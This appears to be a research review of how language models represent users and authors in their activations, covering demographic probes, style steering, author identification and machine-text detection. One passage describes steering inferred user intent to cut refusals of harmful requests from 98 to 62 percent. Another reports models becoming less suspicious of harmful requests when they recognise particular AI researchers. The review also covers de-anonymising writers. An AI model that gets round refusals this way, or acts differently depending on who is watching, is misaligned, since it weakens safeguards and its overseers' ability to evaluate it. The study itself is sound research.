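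The steering results show that moving the activations along a probe's direction changes the advice the model gives, which accuracy alone can't show. They don't answer Viégas's question, however, because a direction that represented "this conversation is about expensive things" would also make the model recommend better hotels. To find out whether a direction represents the user or the wording of the conversation, researchers need conversations in which the two suggest different answers.

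### Users who mention miso soup

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) uses templates to construct such conversations. Each begins with an introduction that either states the user's demographic group ("Hello I am a 16-year-old") or omits it. The user then asks for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits over six rounds. These requests mention items that are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup for Asian users and beer for men. The 14,000 conversations cover 13 groups, defined by age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. The paper studies Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

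The researchers trained their probes only on the introductions, with an extra class for "no information". The probes reached 100 percent accuracy in cross-validation, which isn't surprising when the user has just stated the answer. Their predictions later in the conversation are more interesting. The researchers again ended each input with a statement like "I think the race of this user is" and took the activation there.

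When users stated their group and then discussed neutral items, the probes on Llama still identified the group in over 90 percent of conversations after six rounds. On OLMo, accuracy for age fell to 67 percent.

When users had not stated their identity, mentioning stereotyped items had a large effect on the probes' predictions. The probe on Gemma predicted an Asian user in 98.8 percent of conversations about stereotypically Asian items, compared with 7.4 percent of those about neutral items. For Llama, the figures were 24.6 percent and 0. The models rarely revealed this when asked directly for the user's race or gender, naming the stereotyped group in at most 2 percent of answers. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian items asked Llama for a story about attending a festival of their own culture, it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

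In the remaining conversations, users stated one group and then mentioned items linked to another. For Llama and OLMo, the probes mostly predicted the stated group, except for gender, where they assigned Llama's users the wrong gender up to 38.6 percent of the time. For Gemma, the items affected the probe's predictions for most groups. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56.4 to 74.2 percent of conversations and the stated one in 23.9 to 39.3 percent. Gemma's answers to indirect questions also mentioned the stereotyped gender 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points more often.

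This is better evidence than a high score on role-played conversations, because the probes never saw the stereotyped items in training. A classifier that only counted words in introductions could not connect "miso soup" with "Asian". A model could still connect them through word association alone, without attributing anything to the user. The added statement makes this more likely, since the model is about to predict a word for the user's race and recent words can influence that prediction. The conversations with conflicting cues suggest that the probes detect a mixture of what users say about themselves and what their topics are associated with.

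The probes' predictions also drift in neutral conversations without a stated group. The age probes for Llama and Gemma came to predict a child, and the predictions of Gemma's other probes became more random as the conversation went on. A shift towards a group can therefore be attributed to stereotypes only by comparison with neutral conversations.

The researchers tried to undo the stereotypes by steering with the probes' weights. When a user had stated a group, steering towards it worked well. By the end of the conversation, the model gave the stated group the highest probability in more than 77 percent of conversations, and in 100 percent for many groups. If the steering was too strong, the model answered with only the group's name. When the user had not stated a group, the researchers steered towards "no information", which largely failed. Answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped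 group even more often than before. One possible reason is that the probe learned "no information" from short greetings, and the direction that distinguishes a greeting from a self-description need not remove an assumption.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) found that gender-associated wording in prompts to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct affected the model's outputs, but the name with which the user signed off had no effect. The model's activations strongly encoded the wording, while a probe for the gender of the name reached 71.7 percent at best. That score may be low partly because the method averages activations over all tokens, and a name takes up only a few of them.

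### Guessing the author of ordinary text

Asking a model directly is a simpler way to find out whether it can infer personal attributes. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 research post, gave gpt-3.5-turbo human-written essays and asked, for example, whether the author was male or female. The post measured the probability of each permitted answer and found that the model could infer demographic information accurately.

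Unlike a probe, such a test doesn't involve training a classifier on labelled examples, so the connection between the essay and the answer must already be in the model. The test does not show that the model makes the inference without being asked. It may also underestimate what the model can infer, because post-training discourages guesses about people's gender or ethnicity. In the comments on *Language Models Model Us*, its author considers this plausible and mentions it as a possible reason why GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5.

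*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) recounts that, before chatbots, researchers had recovered the age, gender and personality of bloggers and social media users from their word choice and style. A baseline that uses only word counts can therefore score well above chance on real text too.

A model may also guess a user's demographics when the text contains no evidence of them. *DAIQ* (2025) audited the demographic attributes that models infer from users' questions, and found associations between subject areas and gender that recurred across models. Models made inferences for a stable share of questions across repeated runs and different levels of sampling randomness. The study attributes these inferences to the models' prior assumptions. Consistent inferences can still be wrong, since someone who asks about car repair may well be a woman.

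### Conversations with real people

A single chat about a recipe or a bill contains much less personal material than an essay or a Reddit profile. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of English conversations whose participants had reported their own demographics. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries. The Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States.

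The researchers first gave Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, one PRISM conversation and asked it to choose the user's group from a list. The table compares Kimi's F1 scores with those for always choosing the most common group.

| Attribute | Kimi K2.6 | Most common group |
|---|---|---|
| English proficiency | 70.4 | 58.9 |
| Gender | 58.6 | 49.8 |
| Ethnicity | 68.4 | 73.2 |
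| Religion | 58.8 | 59.9 |
| Marital status | 58.3 | 59.3 |
| Age | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Education | 33.0 | 59.7 |

Kimi did better than this simple rule for only two of the seven attributes. The researchers disabled step-by-step reasoning to save computation, so Kimi might have scored higher with it enabled.

They then trained linear probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, splitting the data by participant. In some of the later layers, the probes generally beat both random guessing and always guessing the most common group, but their scores were low. The best F1 scores were around 40 with all groups included and around 70 with two groups of equal size. English proficiency was again the easiest attribute to predict. Neither baseline uses the text, so both are lower than a baseline that predicts from the user's wording would be.

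The contrast with the 94 to 98 percent for role-played users is large, but the comparison isn't exact because the models, groups and measures differ. These conversations may also contain too little information, and nobody knows how accurately a stranger's education can be guessed at best from one chat. PRISM participants also came from data-labelling platforms, and many were told to discuss their values or a controversial topic, so they may have written differently than they would at home.

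Neplenbroek and colleagues also tested whether these attributes affect the advice users get. They appended questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to each conversation and compared the answers across groups. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups was $360 on average and at most $571. Individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000.

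Most of the predictable variation in recommended salaries came from the conversation's topic. For Llama on the Community Alignment Dataset, a regression on features of the conversation and the user accounted for 78 percent of the variance. Recommended salaries were higher in conversations about luxury travel and lower in those about job searches. For Gemma on PRISM, the average difference between two users' recommended salaries was as follows:

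| | Same demographic group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | $1,494 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,678 | $1,681 |

A different topic adds about $180 to the difference, while a different group adds at most $14. Much of the variation remains even when the topic and group are the same.

Groups can receive different advice even if the model doesn't infer who anyone is. Younger participants talked about job searches more often, and these conversations lowered the recommended salary. This is an example of Viégas's word model, and it makes unequal advice weak evidence of a user model.

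### What the model believes about its user

A chatbot's behaviour may depend more on who the model takes the user to be than on who the user is. Holmov, Huang and colleagues therefore used the model's own answers as labels in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026). They took about 27,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and 31,000 adversarial prompts written to get past safety training. After each conversation or prompt, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including gender, income, emotional state and whether the user's intent was benign or adversarial. They varied the wording and order of the options and averaged the resulting probabilities.

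Their method looks for a short vector that carries these beliefs. It uses two copies of the same frozen model. One copy reads the conversation, and a matrix $A$ compresses its activation $h_{\text{conv}}$ to 128 numbers. The other copy sees only the question about the user, and a second matrix $B$ adds the compressed information to its activation:

$$v = A\,h_{\text{conv}}, \qquad \tilde h_{\text{question}} = h_{\text{question}} + B\,v$$

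Training adjusts $A$ and $B$ until the copy that isn't given the conversation produces nearly the same answers as the model that is. The copy gets all its information about the user through $v$.

Linear probes on $v$ recovered the model's beliefs almost as well as probes on the full activations, scoring at most 4 points lower. For steering, $v$ was much better. Steering Llama-3.1-8B on $v$ from one value of an attribute towards another changed 78 percent of its answers about that attribute, compared with 21 percent for steering on the full activations and 13 percent for a random vector of the same length. The advantage was smaller in OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-8B, at 23 and 13 points. The steering wasn't very selective, since it also changed 37 percent of Llama's answers about the other twelve attributes.

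Holmov and colleagues also trained probes in the style of *Reading Between the Prompts*, on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. These probes had F1 scores of 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on activations from natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on such conversations, and still scored 0.58 to 0.72 on the prompts with explicit cues. The researchers conclude that a model can represent a stated identity quite differently from one inferred from conversation.

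The labels may explain part of the gap. In the prompts with cues, the label is what the user said. In natural conversations, it is the model's top choice from a list that has no option for "can't tell". When a conversation contains little evidence about the user, the three models default to one who is male, European, middle-income and apolitical, and they are confident only that this user is benign. A label of "male" may therefore often reflect a lack of evidence, and a probe trained on stated identities can't be expected to predict such labels.

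The model's beliefs about the user's intent are also related to whether it refuses a request. In Llama-3.1-8B, the position of $v$ on the axis from adversarial to benign predicted refusals with 88 percent accuracy across 390 prompts. This could reflect the request alone, because a harmful request is the main evidence that a user has bad intentions. Steering gives somewhat better evidence, since moving the inferred intent towards benign lowered the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 98 to 62 percent without changing their text. Adding random vectors or steering the user's gender had a much weaker effect. But the intent direction comes from the difference between conversations that the model judged adversarial and benign, which also differ in how harmful their content is, so adding it might make the request itself look more innocent.

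### Models that describe activations in words

Both the ordinary probes and the 128-number vector require researchers to decide in advance which attributes to look for. An alternative is to train a language model to answer free-form questions about another model's activations. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) introduced this task in *LatentQA* and fine-tuned a decoder on activations paired with questions and answers.

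Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems, applied the approach to chatbot users in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (2025). They were concerned about cases such as a model that infers a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's fears. Their decoder recovered what a model had inferred about its user better than asking the model directly, and it also worked in new contexts. It predicted how the model would behave after targeted edits to its internals. A readable description needs this kind of check because a fluent decoder could make up a plausible user from a few words in the activations.

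In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) jointly trained an encoder that compresses a model's activations and a decoder that predicts the model's behaviour from the compressed version. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method that requires no questions. One copy of the model turns an activation into a text description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, yet the descriptions of activations from Claude models mention traits of the user such as gender. A good reconstruction shows that the text carries information about the activation, but some statements in the text may still be false.

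*User Awareness in Frontier Models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) found that some current models behave differently when they infer that their user is a particular AI researcher or works for a particular AI organisation. Models can infer this from the user's email address, which coding tools often put in the prompt, and they can recognise some people from their writing style alone. With such users, models including Claude Sonnet 5 can report less confidence about their own behaviour and be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. The effects vary between models and between the people they recognise.

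## Who wrote a literary passage, and in what style

The subject of a text is often the easiest clue to its author. A passage about harpoons is more likely to come from Herman Melville than from Jane Austen, but a classifier that relies on this has learned nothing about either author's style. Scholars of authorship have therefore long studied words that have little to do with the subject. In a 1963 study, Mosteller and Wallace applied this method to the disputed Federalist Papers, and Alexander Hamilton's use of "upon" helped distinguish his essays from James Madison's.

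Counting such words requires long texts, because a 30-word passage may well contain no "upon". Language models can identify authors from much shorter texts. It is harder to tell whether their activations represent an author's style, because a novel's style appears alongside its characters' names, setting and period.

### George Eliot against Virginia Woolf

Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, looked for signs of authorship in the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, a small base model with 16 layers. They cut novels from Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, into consecutive chunks, typically 8 to 128 tokens long. They did not align the chunks with sentence boundaries, so a chunk could end at a comma or in the middle of a word. For each chunk, they recorded the activation at the last token after every layer.

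The researchers mainly compared George Eliot's *Silas Marner* with Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. They reduced the activations to their 64 main directions of variation, fitted a linear classifier to 70 percent of the chunks and tested it on the rest. In deeper layers and with longer chunks, the classifier was right more than 90 percent of the time. It did much worse in the first layers, where attention has not yet brought much information from earlier tokens to the last one. Three other small base models showed the same pattern.

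It isn't clear what the classifier detects. The data contains one novel by each author, and chunks from both novels appear in the training and test sets. The classifier could use the names Silas and Clarissa, the contrast between an English village and London, or the 64 years between the two books. A probe for the date of a text might separate the novels just as well.

A larger experiment included 13 books by seven authors. A non-linear probe with three hidden layers identified the right book for 75 percent of the 128-token chunks, compared with about 8 percent for random guessing. Many of its errors were between books by the same author:

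| Author | Books | Confusion between the author's own books (%) | Confusion with other authors' books (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawthorne | *The House of the Seven Gables*, *The Scarlet Letter* | 45.6 | 3.3 |
| Woolf | *Night and Day*, *The Voyage Out* | 44.8 | 2.1 |
| Austen | *Emma*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Sense and Sensibility* | 37.5 | 1.5 |
| Twain | *Life on the Mississippi*, *Roughing It* | 13.3 | 2.3 |
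| Melville | *Moby Dick*, *Pierre* | 6.6 | 2.1 |

Sarfati and colleagues see this as evidence that the activations encode style, because an author's books differ in topic, but some of them don't differ much. Austen's three novels are all about courtship among the English gentry, and both of Hawthorne's are set in Massachusetts. Among books by the same author, the probe confused Melville's two least often, and one of those takes place mostly at sea and the other on land. If the probe relied mainly on style, it should have confused them more often. It still confused them about three times as often as it confused either with another author's book, so it may have detected a weak signal of Melville himself, or of the early 1850s, when both books appeared.

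To test whether the classifiers relied on topic, the researchers also had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write novels in a nineteenth-century style on six themes, including guilt, sailing and marriage. Linear classifiers on Llama's activations could tell the two models' texts apart. The themes are unlikely to explain this, but character names might, because each model invents its own and a classifier can learn them from the training chunks.

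A probe can reach its best accuracy at telling Eliot from Woolf using about 16 of the main directions of variation in Llama-3.2-1B's activations, which have 2,048 dimensions. The difference between the two novels is therefore among the larger differences in the activations. The training-order signal in the alias experiments was much fainter.

### Shuffled words and translated novels

To find out whether the signal comes from word choice or sentence structure, Sarfati and colleagues shuffled the chunks, moving either single tokens or whole blocks of 4 or 32 tokens. Linear probes still separated Eliot from Woolf with 97, 95 and 92 percent accuracy. Accuracy was 98 to 100 percent when the researchers used different block sizes for the two novels, but this is little evidence about authorship. They note that texts shuffled at different scales are perfectly separable, so a probe can succeed by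 detecting the shuffling.

When every token moves independently, the only information left is which tokens occur and how often. The 97 percent therefore shows that vocabulary is enough to separate these two novels. A program that counts words has the same information and needs no language model. If both authors are equally likely at first, and $n_w$ is the number of times that word $w$ occurs in a passage, such a program can compute

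$$\log\frac{p(\text{Eliot}\mid\text{passage})}{p(\text{Woolf}\mid\text{passage})} \approx \sum_w n_w \log\frac{p(w\mid\text{Eliot})}{p(w\mid\text{Woolf})}$$

The total evidence from the words is the same in any order, and small differences in word frequency add up quickly. If each word of an Eliot passage raises the odds that Eliot wrote it by a factor of 1.05 on average, 100 words raise even odds to about 130 to 1.

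Sarfati and colleagues report no baseline of this kind, and without one we can't tell whether the activations contain anything about authorship beyond the words themselves. They also seem to have fitted new probes to the shuffled text, which shows what a probe can use when word order is gone. To learn what a probe for ordinary text relies on, they would have to train it on intact chunks and test it on shuffled ones.

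The translation test used *Madame Bovary* by Gustave Flaubert, *Ninety-Three* by Victor Hugo and *Germinal* by Émile Zola. A probe trained to distinguish Flaubert from Hugo in French was 79 percent accurate on French text and 82 percent accurate on the English translations. For pairs that included Zola, accuracy was 63 to 65 percent in both languages. The difference between two authors' average activations also pointed in a similar direction in French and English. The cosine similarity was 0.4 to 0.5, compared with almost exactly 0 for random directions.

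So the probe can't depend on particular French words, apart from names. But a translation preserves a novel's content much better than its style. *Madame Bovary* is still about a doctor's wife in provincial Normandy and *Ninety-Three* about civil war, and characters such as Emma and Gauvain keep their names. The transfer is good evidence that the model represents content similarly in both languages, but only weak evidence that it represents Flaubert's style. Comparing two translations of the same novel would help separate style from content, because only the wording would differ.

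### Single sentences from unseen novels

Hicke and Mimno (2025), in *Looking for the inner music*, used single sentences of 20 to 50 words from 81 novels from 1839 to 1937, three by each of 27 authors. For each author, they trained models on sentences from two novels and tested them on unused sentences from those two and on sentences from the third. They also included word-count baselines.

They fine-tuned Llama-3 8B and several sizes of Google's Flan-T5 to output the author's name. Fine-tuning shows how much can be inferred about the author from a short sentence but, as with the Korean documents, it can't show what a model represented beforehand. Llama-3 and the largest Flan-T5 named the right author more than half the time overall. On the withheld novels, their accuracy was roughly 24 percent, about 6.5 times that of random guessing. The gap suggests that much of what the models learned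 was specific to particular novels, which would be expected if they relied partly on names and settings. Both models were still more accurate than the two baselines, which used only word frequencies.

Memory could explain some of this advantage. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 correctly named the author of 33 percent of the sentences without a list to choose from. The largest Flan-T5 did so for only one of about 8,000 sentences. Llama-3 was more accurate for authors with longer Wikipedia pages, with a correlation of 0.65. It correctly attributed 88 percent of the sentences by Charles Dickens but only about 1 percent of those by Marie Corelli, a bestselling novelist who is now little read. After fine-tuning, its accuracy fell to 44 percent on Dickens and rose to 62 percent on Corelli.

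Hicke and Mimno attribute the correct answers before fine-tuning to memorised text, because they assume a base model is unlikely to have a profile of each author's style. But the model needn't have memorised whole sentences. One sentence mentions Mrs. Sowerberry, and knowing that she appears in *Oliver Twist* would be enough to identify the author.

They then changed the test sentences from the withheld novels without retraining the models. Hiding proper nouns reduced Llama-3's accuracy by about 9 percent and Flan-T5's by about 4 percent on average. Shuffling the words reduced accuracy much more, and made the largest Flan-T5 less accurate than the better word-count baseline, although both received the same words.

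This need not contradict the shuffling results for Eliot and Woolf, because the experiments measure different things. A probe trained on shuffled text can separate two novels by vocabulary alone, even if a model trained on intact sentences depends heavily on word order. Shuffled sentences are also unlike anything in Flan-T5's fine-tuning data, which alone would probably make the model less accurate.

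Hiding common function words such as "the" and "of" also lowered accuracy a lot, but hiding the same number of random words lowered it even more, by about 8 percent for Llama-3 and 0.5 percent for Flan-T5. So the function words that scholars of authorship traditionally favour are no more important to these models than other words.

Hicke and Mimno also examined how authors use their words. Before fine-tuning Flan-T5, they ran the training sentences through it and averaged the activations for each word within each author. The fine-tuned model was better at identifying authors whose averages were further from the norm, with a correlation of 0.57. This fits the idea that the base model already represents differences in usage. However, the measure also counts words that an author never uses, so part of the correlation may come from which words authors use rather than how they use them.

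The genre test used sentences from 30 novels by 30 authors, in five genres such as horror and mystery. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3 chose the right genre from a list for 57 percent of the sentences and Flan-T5 for 44 percent, where random guessing would get 20 percent. Flan-T5 could hardly name any of the authors, so it probably didn't get the genre by recognising the books. Removing capital letters and punctuation slightly reduced accuracy for authors but hardly affected it for genres. This makes sense because punctuation is a personal habit and genre depends largely on subject.

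### The same information, used differently

A model may represent features of style without using them well to identify authors. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, studied this in models that search a collection of scholarly papers for passages by the same group of authors. All the models started from ModernBERT, a small network that reads text but doesn't generate it, and were trained on the same data. In training, the matching passage came from a different paper and the wrong answers came from the same field, which made topic less useful as a clue.

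The models differed in how they compared two passages. With mean pooling, a model averages the activations of all tokens in each passage and takes the cosine of the angle between the averages. With late interaction, it keeps the activations $a_i$ and $p_j$ of the individual tokens, matches each token of one passage with the most similar token of the other, and adds up the similarities:

$$s_{\text{mean}} = \cos(\bar a, \bar p), \qquad s_{\text{late}} = \sum_i \max_j \cos(a_i, p_j)$$

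The mean-pooling model found 12.1 percent of the matching passages in its top 20 results, and the late-interaction model found 48.5 percent. E5, an off-the-shelf model for searching text by meaning, found 16.7 percent without training on authorship.

Kulumba and colleagues fitted linear probes at every layer for style features such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of "the". The results were almost the same for all four models, including E5. The best R² in each model was between 0.575 and 0.580 for average word length, and 0.496 for the frequency of "the". The probe scores therefore don't explain why one model finds four times as many matches as another.

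The probes use the average activation over all tokens, whereas the late-interaction model compares tokens one by one. Its training may have improved the representation of individual tokens in ways that don't show up in the average. The researchers caution that their result doesn't mean the models' full activations are equivalent.

They also used activation swapping to find where the models combine the information they use to identify authors. They ran a model on a passage by the wrong author, replaced its activations at one layer with those from the matching passage, and checked whether the correct ranking returned. The ranking returned in more than 75 percent of cases from layer 10 with a variant of mean pooling, but only from layer 16 with late interaction. Their explanation is that mean pooling forces a model to put everything about the author into a form that survives averaging, while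 late interaction lets it keep refining individual tokens.

The exact layers are hard to interpret. Replacing the activations of every token in the late-interaction model would make all later layers compute exactly what they compute for the matching passage, so the ranking would recover fully whichever layer was swapped. Presumably the swaps replaced only some of the activations. The experiment also used only 148 sets of passages, and its scholarly texts, most of which have several authors, are very different from novels.

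### Steering towards one person's style

If activations contain a direction for a person's style, adding it should make a model write more like that person. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, tested this with one vector per user. They took texts that a user had written, such as headlines or tweets, and had GPT-3.5 write a version for each of the same tasks. The style vector is the average difference between the activations at the end of the two versions:

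$$s_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat y_i)\right)$$

Here $x_i$ is the task, $y_i$ is the user's text and $\hat y_i$ is GPT-3.5's text. Zhang and colleagues added a multiple of this vector at every token that Llama-2-7B-chat generated, and measured how much the output overlapped with what the user had written. The overlap rose by 26 percent for titles of scholarly papers and 13 percent for tweets, but by only 0.2 percent for abstracts. Subtracting the vector made the output less like the user's writing.

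They also fitted linear probes to distinguish each user's texts from GPT-3.5's. On average, the probes ranked a random text by the user above a random one by GPT-3.5 more than 85 percent of the time at every layer. The researchers conclude that the model encodes each user's style throughout its layers, but a probe could reach the same score by detecting machine writing, without any information about the individual. The style vector may likewise be partly a direction for "less like GPT-3.5", which could bring the output closer to almost any human's text. Probes that separate one user from other users would avoid this problem, as would a test that steers with another user's vector.

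There is some evidence that the vectors carry more specific information. One user often wrote headlines with a colon and the words "tips for", and with this user's vector the model produced "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". When the researchers rewrote the user's old headlines to end in exclamation marks and recomputed the vector, the new headline also ended in one. This is a single example of a simple habit, but a general direction for human writing would not explain it.

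A single vector may also be too crude, because a writer could be formal in vocabulary but playful in imagery. So in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) built separate directions for aspects such as tone, perspective, structure and figurative language. They had a language model rewrite a sample of the author's text to reverse one aspect, for example by making figurative language literal. The direction for that aspect is the average activation on the original text minus the average activation on the rewrites.

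The directions for different aspects turned out to be similar, so they share a large common component. After the researchers removed it, 60 percent of the pairs pointed in partly opposite directions. To test whether these remainders matter, they steered with

$$v(\lambda) = u + \lambda r$$

where $u$ is the common component and $r$ combines the remainders. They measured how similar the output was to the author's writing with a separate model trained to recognise style. With $u$ alone, the score was 0.267. It rose to 0.339 when they added the remainders ($\lambda = 1$) and fell to 0.153 when they reversed them ($\lambda = -1$). Steering with the remainders alone gave a negative score. The remainders do carry information about style, then, but only in combination with the common component.

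Combining several aspects helped only modestly. On development data from Reddit, the best combination of four aspects scored 0.485, while figurative language alone scored 0.463. Averaging the four directions scored 0.442, because their differences partly cancel out. An ordinary single style vector scored 0.055, but having several dimensions can't explain most of that gap, because the direction for figurative language is also a single vector. On the Reddit test data, the ordinary style vector scored 0.655 and the combination 0.678 with one of the two steered models. With the other, they scored 0.552 and 0.676.

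The aspects are not cleanly separated either. When GPT-4.1 judged which aspect each rewrite had changed most, it picked the intended one for 94 percent of the rewrites meant to change tone, but for only 26 percent of those meant to change structure, since it is hard to change the structure of an argument without changing anything else.

The common component may again reflect machine writing. The author's own text seems to be the starting point for every aspect, and a language model wrote all the rewrites, so every direction points from machine text towards human text. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that the component could partly reflect the model that wrote the rewrites. They call the component an "authorship backbone", but to justify the name they would have to show that it differs between authors.

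### Naming the author of an unsigned text

Steering and probing both start from labelled samples of an author's work. Some current models can name the author of an unsigned text without samples in the prompt. Users often call this ability "truesight", a term that also covers inferring an author's age, nationality or other traits.

In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 had identified her from unpublished drafts, including text from her schooldays. According to SFist's *Writer discovers Claude Opus can identify her from 125 words* (2026), a friend got the same result on another computer, and so did Piper when she used the model without any account information. The model also identified her from a film review, a student progress report and a piece of fiction. Other models were much less accurate.

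Others soon repeated the experiment. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes the columnist Megan McArdle, whom Claude identified from 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens reports that the model also recognised his much less widely read blog. The shortest example is in *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7*, where Järviniemi got his own name about half the time from two brief messages translated from Finnish. The messages contain clues besides style, because they discuss experiments on language models and mention a list of about 20 Finns.

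Such reports show that identification is possible but not how often it works, because people whom the model fails to recognise have less reason to write about it. A model's answers can also understate what it could infer. In an exchange quoted in *Claude doesn't know who you are*, Claude Opus 4.8 needed four rounds of persuasion before it would guess the author of a text, and its first twenty names were all wrong. Opus 4.7 named the right author immediately from the same prompt. *Truesight* proposed, but did not run, a benchmark with masked names, paraphrased texts, authors who had never published anything, and a comparison with traditional methods based on word frequencies.

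In the largest test so far, *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked them to name its author, without web access or a list of candidates. Their main collection is 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 people wrote for a machine learning conference in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names were ever public, so no model can have memorised the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55.5 percent of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 48.8 percent, Gemini 4 Argon 37.7 percent, GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3 percent and the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4 percent.

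Fable 5.2 correctly identified the usernames behind recent Reddit comments 31 percent of the time, and 69 percent for people with more than 500 posts in the past year. Its stated confidence was also a good guide to whether an answer was right. When it gave a confidence of 25 percent or more, it was correct 87 percent of the time.

Accuracy depended strongly on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen in training. Desai and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, so they gave each model the person's name and asked it to rate its familiarity with them. On stories published after its release, Opus 5.5 identified the author of 92 percent of those by writers it rated as very familiar, 20 percent of those by moderately familiar writers and none of the 91 by unfamiliar ones. These results make Hicke and Mimno's assumption doubtful for the newest models, which can link an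 unseen text to an author familiar from other writing.

That connection may come from content rather than style. A review reveals what its author works on and which papers they think everyone should cite, and in a narrow field this may leave only a few candidates. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 79 percent of the comments in a Reddit forum on the programming language C++, but only 13 percent in one on anthropology. Opus 5.5 identified none of the users without earlier activity in the same forum. Having an AI rewrite a text was only a partial defence, because clues in the content remain.

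Raising the reasoning effort from lowest to highest barely changed Fable 5.2's accuracy for Reddit users it rated as very familiar (88 to 89 percent), but increased it from 8 to 38 percent for those it rated as slightly familiar. This suggests that a model recognises some authors almost immediately, so a probe might be able to read their identity from the activations. For other authors, the model may have to work out the name step by step, and the activations at the end of the text may not yet contain it.

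### A proposal to measure truesight from the inside

These tests prompt the model for an author's name. They don't show how much the model infers about authors without being prompted, or whether it uses those inferences to predict text. In *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, a proposal dated 2025, the essayist Gwern suggests investigating this with sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a few active features from a large set.

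The procedure would start with several texts by one author on different topics. Researchers would discard the features that change with the topic and keep those that stay active across the texts as the author's "persona". They could then fix author X's persona in the activations while the model predicts a text by author Y. The increase in the prediction penalty, measured for example in bits per character, would show how much the model's predictions depend on knowing the author. With the persona in place, they could also ask the model questions, such as where it comes from, to see what it has inferred about the author. Repeating the procedure with increasingly long samples would show how much text the model needs.

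Gwern reports no results, but the idea addresses the question that the literary probes leave open, which is whether the model uses what it represents about an author. The size of the effect would need careful interpretation. In the earlier example of two authors who differ in how often they write "whilst", the average penalty per choice on author A's text was 0.673 for a forecast that knows the author and 0.754 for one that treats both authors as equally likely. A forecast that wrongly assumes author B would have a penalty of

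$$-0.6\ln 0.2 - 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 1.055$$

The penalty for imposing the wrong author is therefore 0.382, compared with only 0.081 for not knowing the author. In this case, Gwern's measure would overstate the value of author inference almost fivefold. Removing the persona features without replacing them would come closer to the right comparison. Either way, the researchers would need to make changes of the same size to random features as a control. They would also need authors who write about many subjects. If an author wrote only about whales, the features that stay active across their texts would include features for whales.

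## Whether a text was written by a person or a model

Telling machine-written text from human writing is easier than identifying which novelist wrote a passage, because there are only two classes and researchers can generate as many machine texts as they need. Linear probes on language models' activations separate the two classes very well. But when researchers ask the models directly, the answers are often close to chance and sometimes worse, even though the models produce such text themselves.

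### Probes as detectors

Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, took the last token's activation at each layer of Llama-3-8B and reduced it from 4,096 numbers to 100, using the main directions of variation. They then fitted a logistic regression at each layer and averaged the scores over all layers. The texts came from four public benchmarks, each with four subsets that differ in domain, language, generating model or writing task.

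They measured success by AUC, the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, so 0.5 is chance. The table averages their results over the four subsets of each benchmark. For comparison, it includes RoBERTa, a smaller model that they fine-tuned for the task and one of the strongest of the 16 other detectors they tested. "Unfamiliar" means that they trained on one subset and tested on another from the same benchmark.

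| Subsets differ in | Probe, familiar | RoBERTa, familiar | Probe, unfamiliar | RoBERTa, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Language | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Generating model | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Writing task | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

The probes' performance drops much less than RoBERTa's when the domain changes, and they come close to their best performance with 10 to 100 training texts. Although the training labels were only "human" and "machine", the probe's score also rises with how heavily an AI has edited a human text.

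On Wikipedia articles, human and machine text are already visibly separated at layer 6 in a plot of the activations' two main directions of variation. More flexible probes did worse than linear ones. Quaremba and colleagues take this as support for a linear boundary between the classes, though overfitting could have the same effect. They suggest that the classes may separate because activations for machine text vary less and in fewer directions. For example, in most middle and later layers, the main direction accounts for a larger share of the total variance for machine text than for human text.

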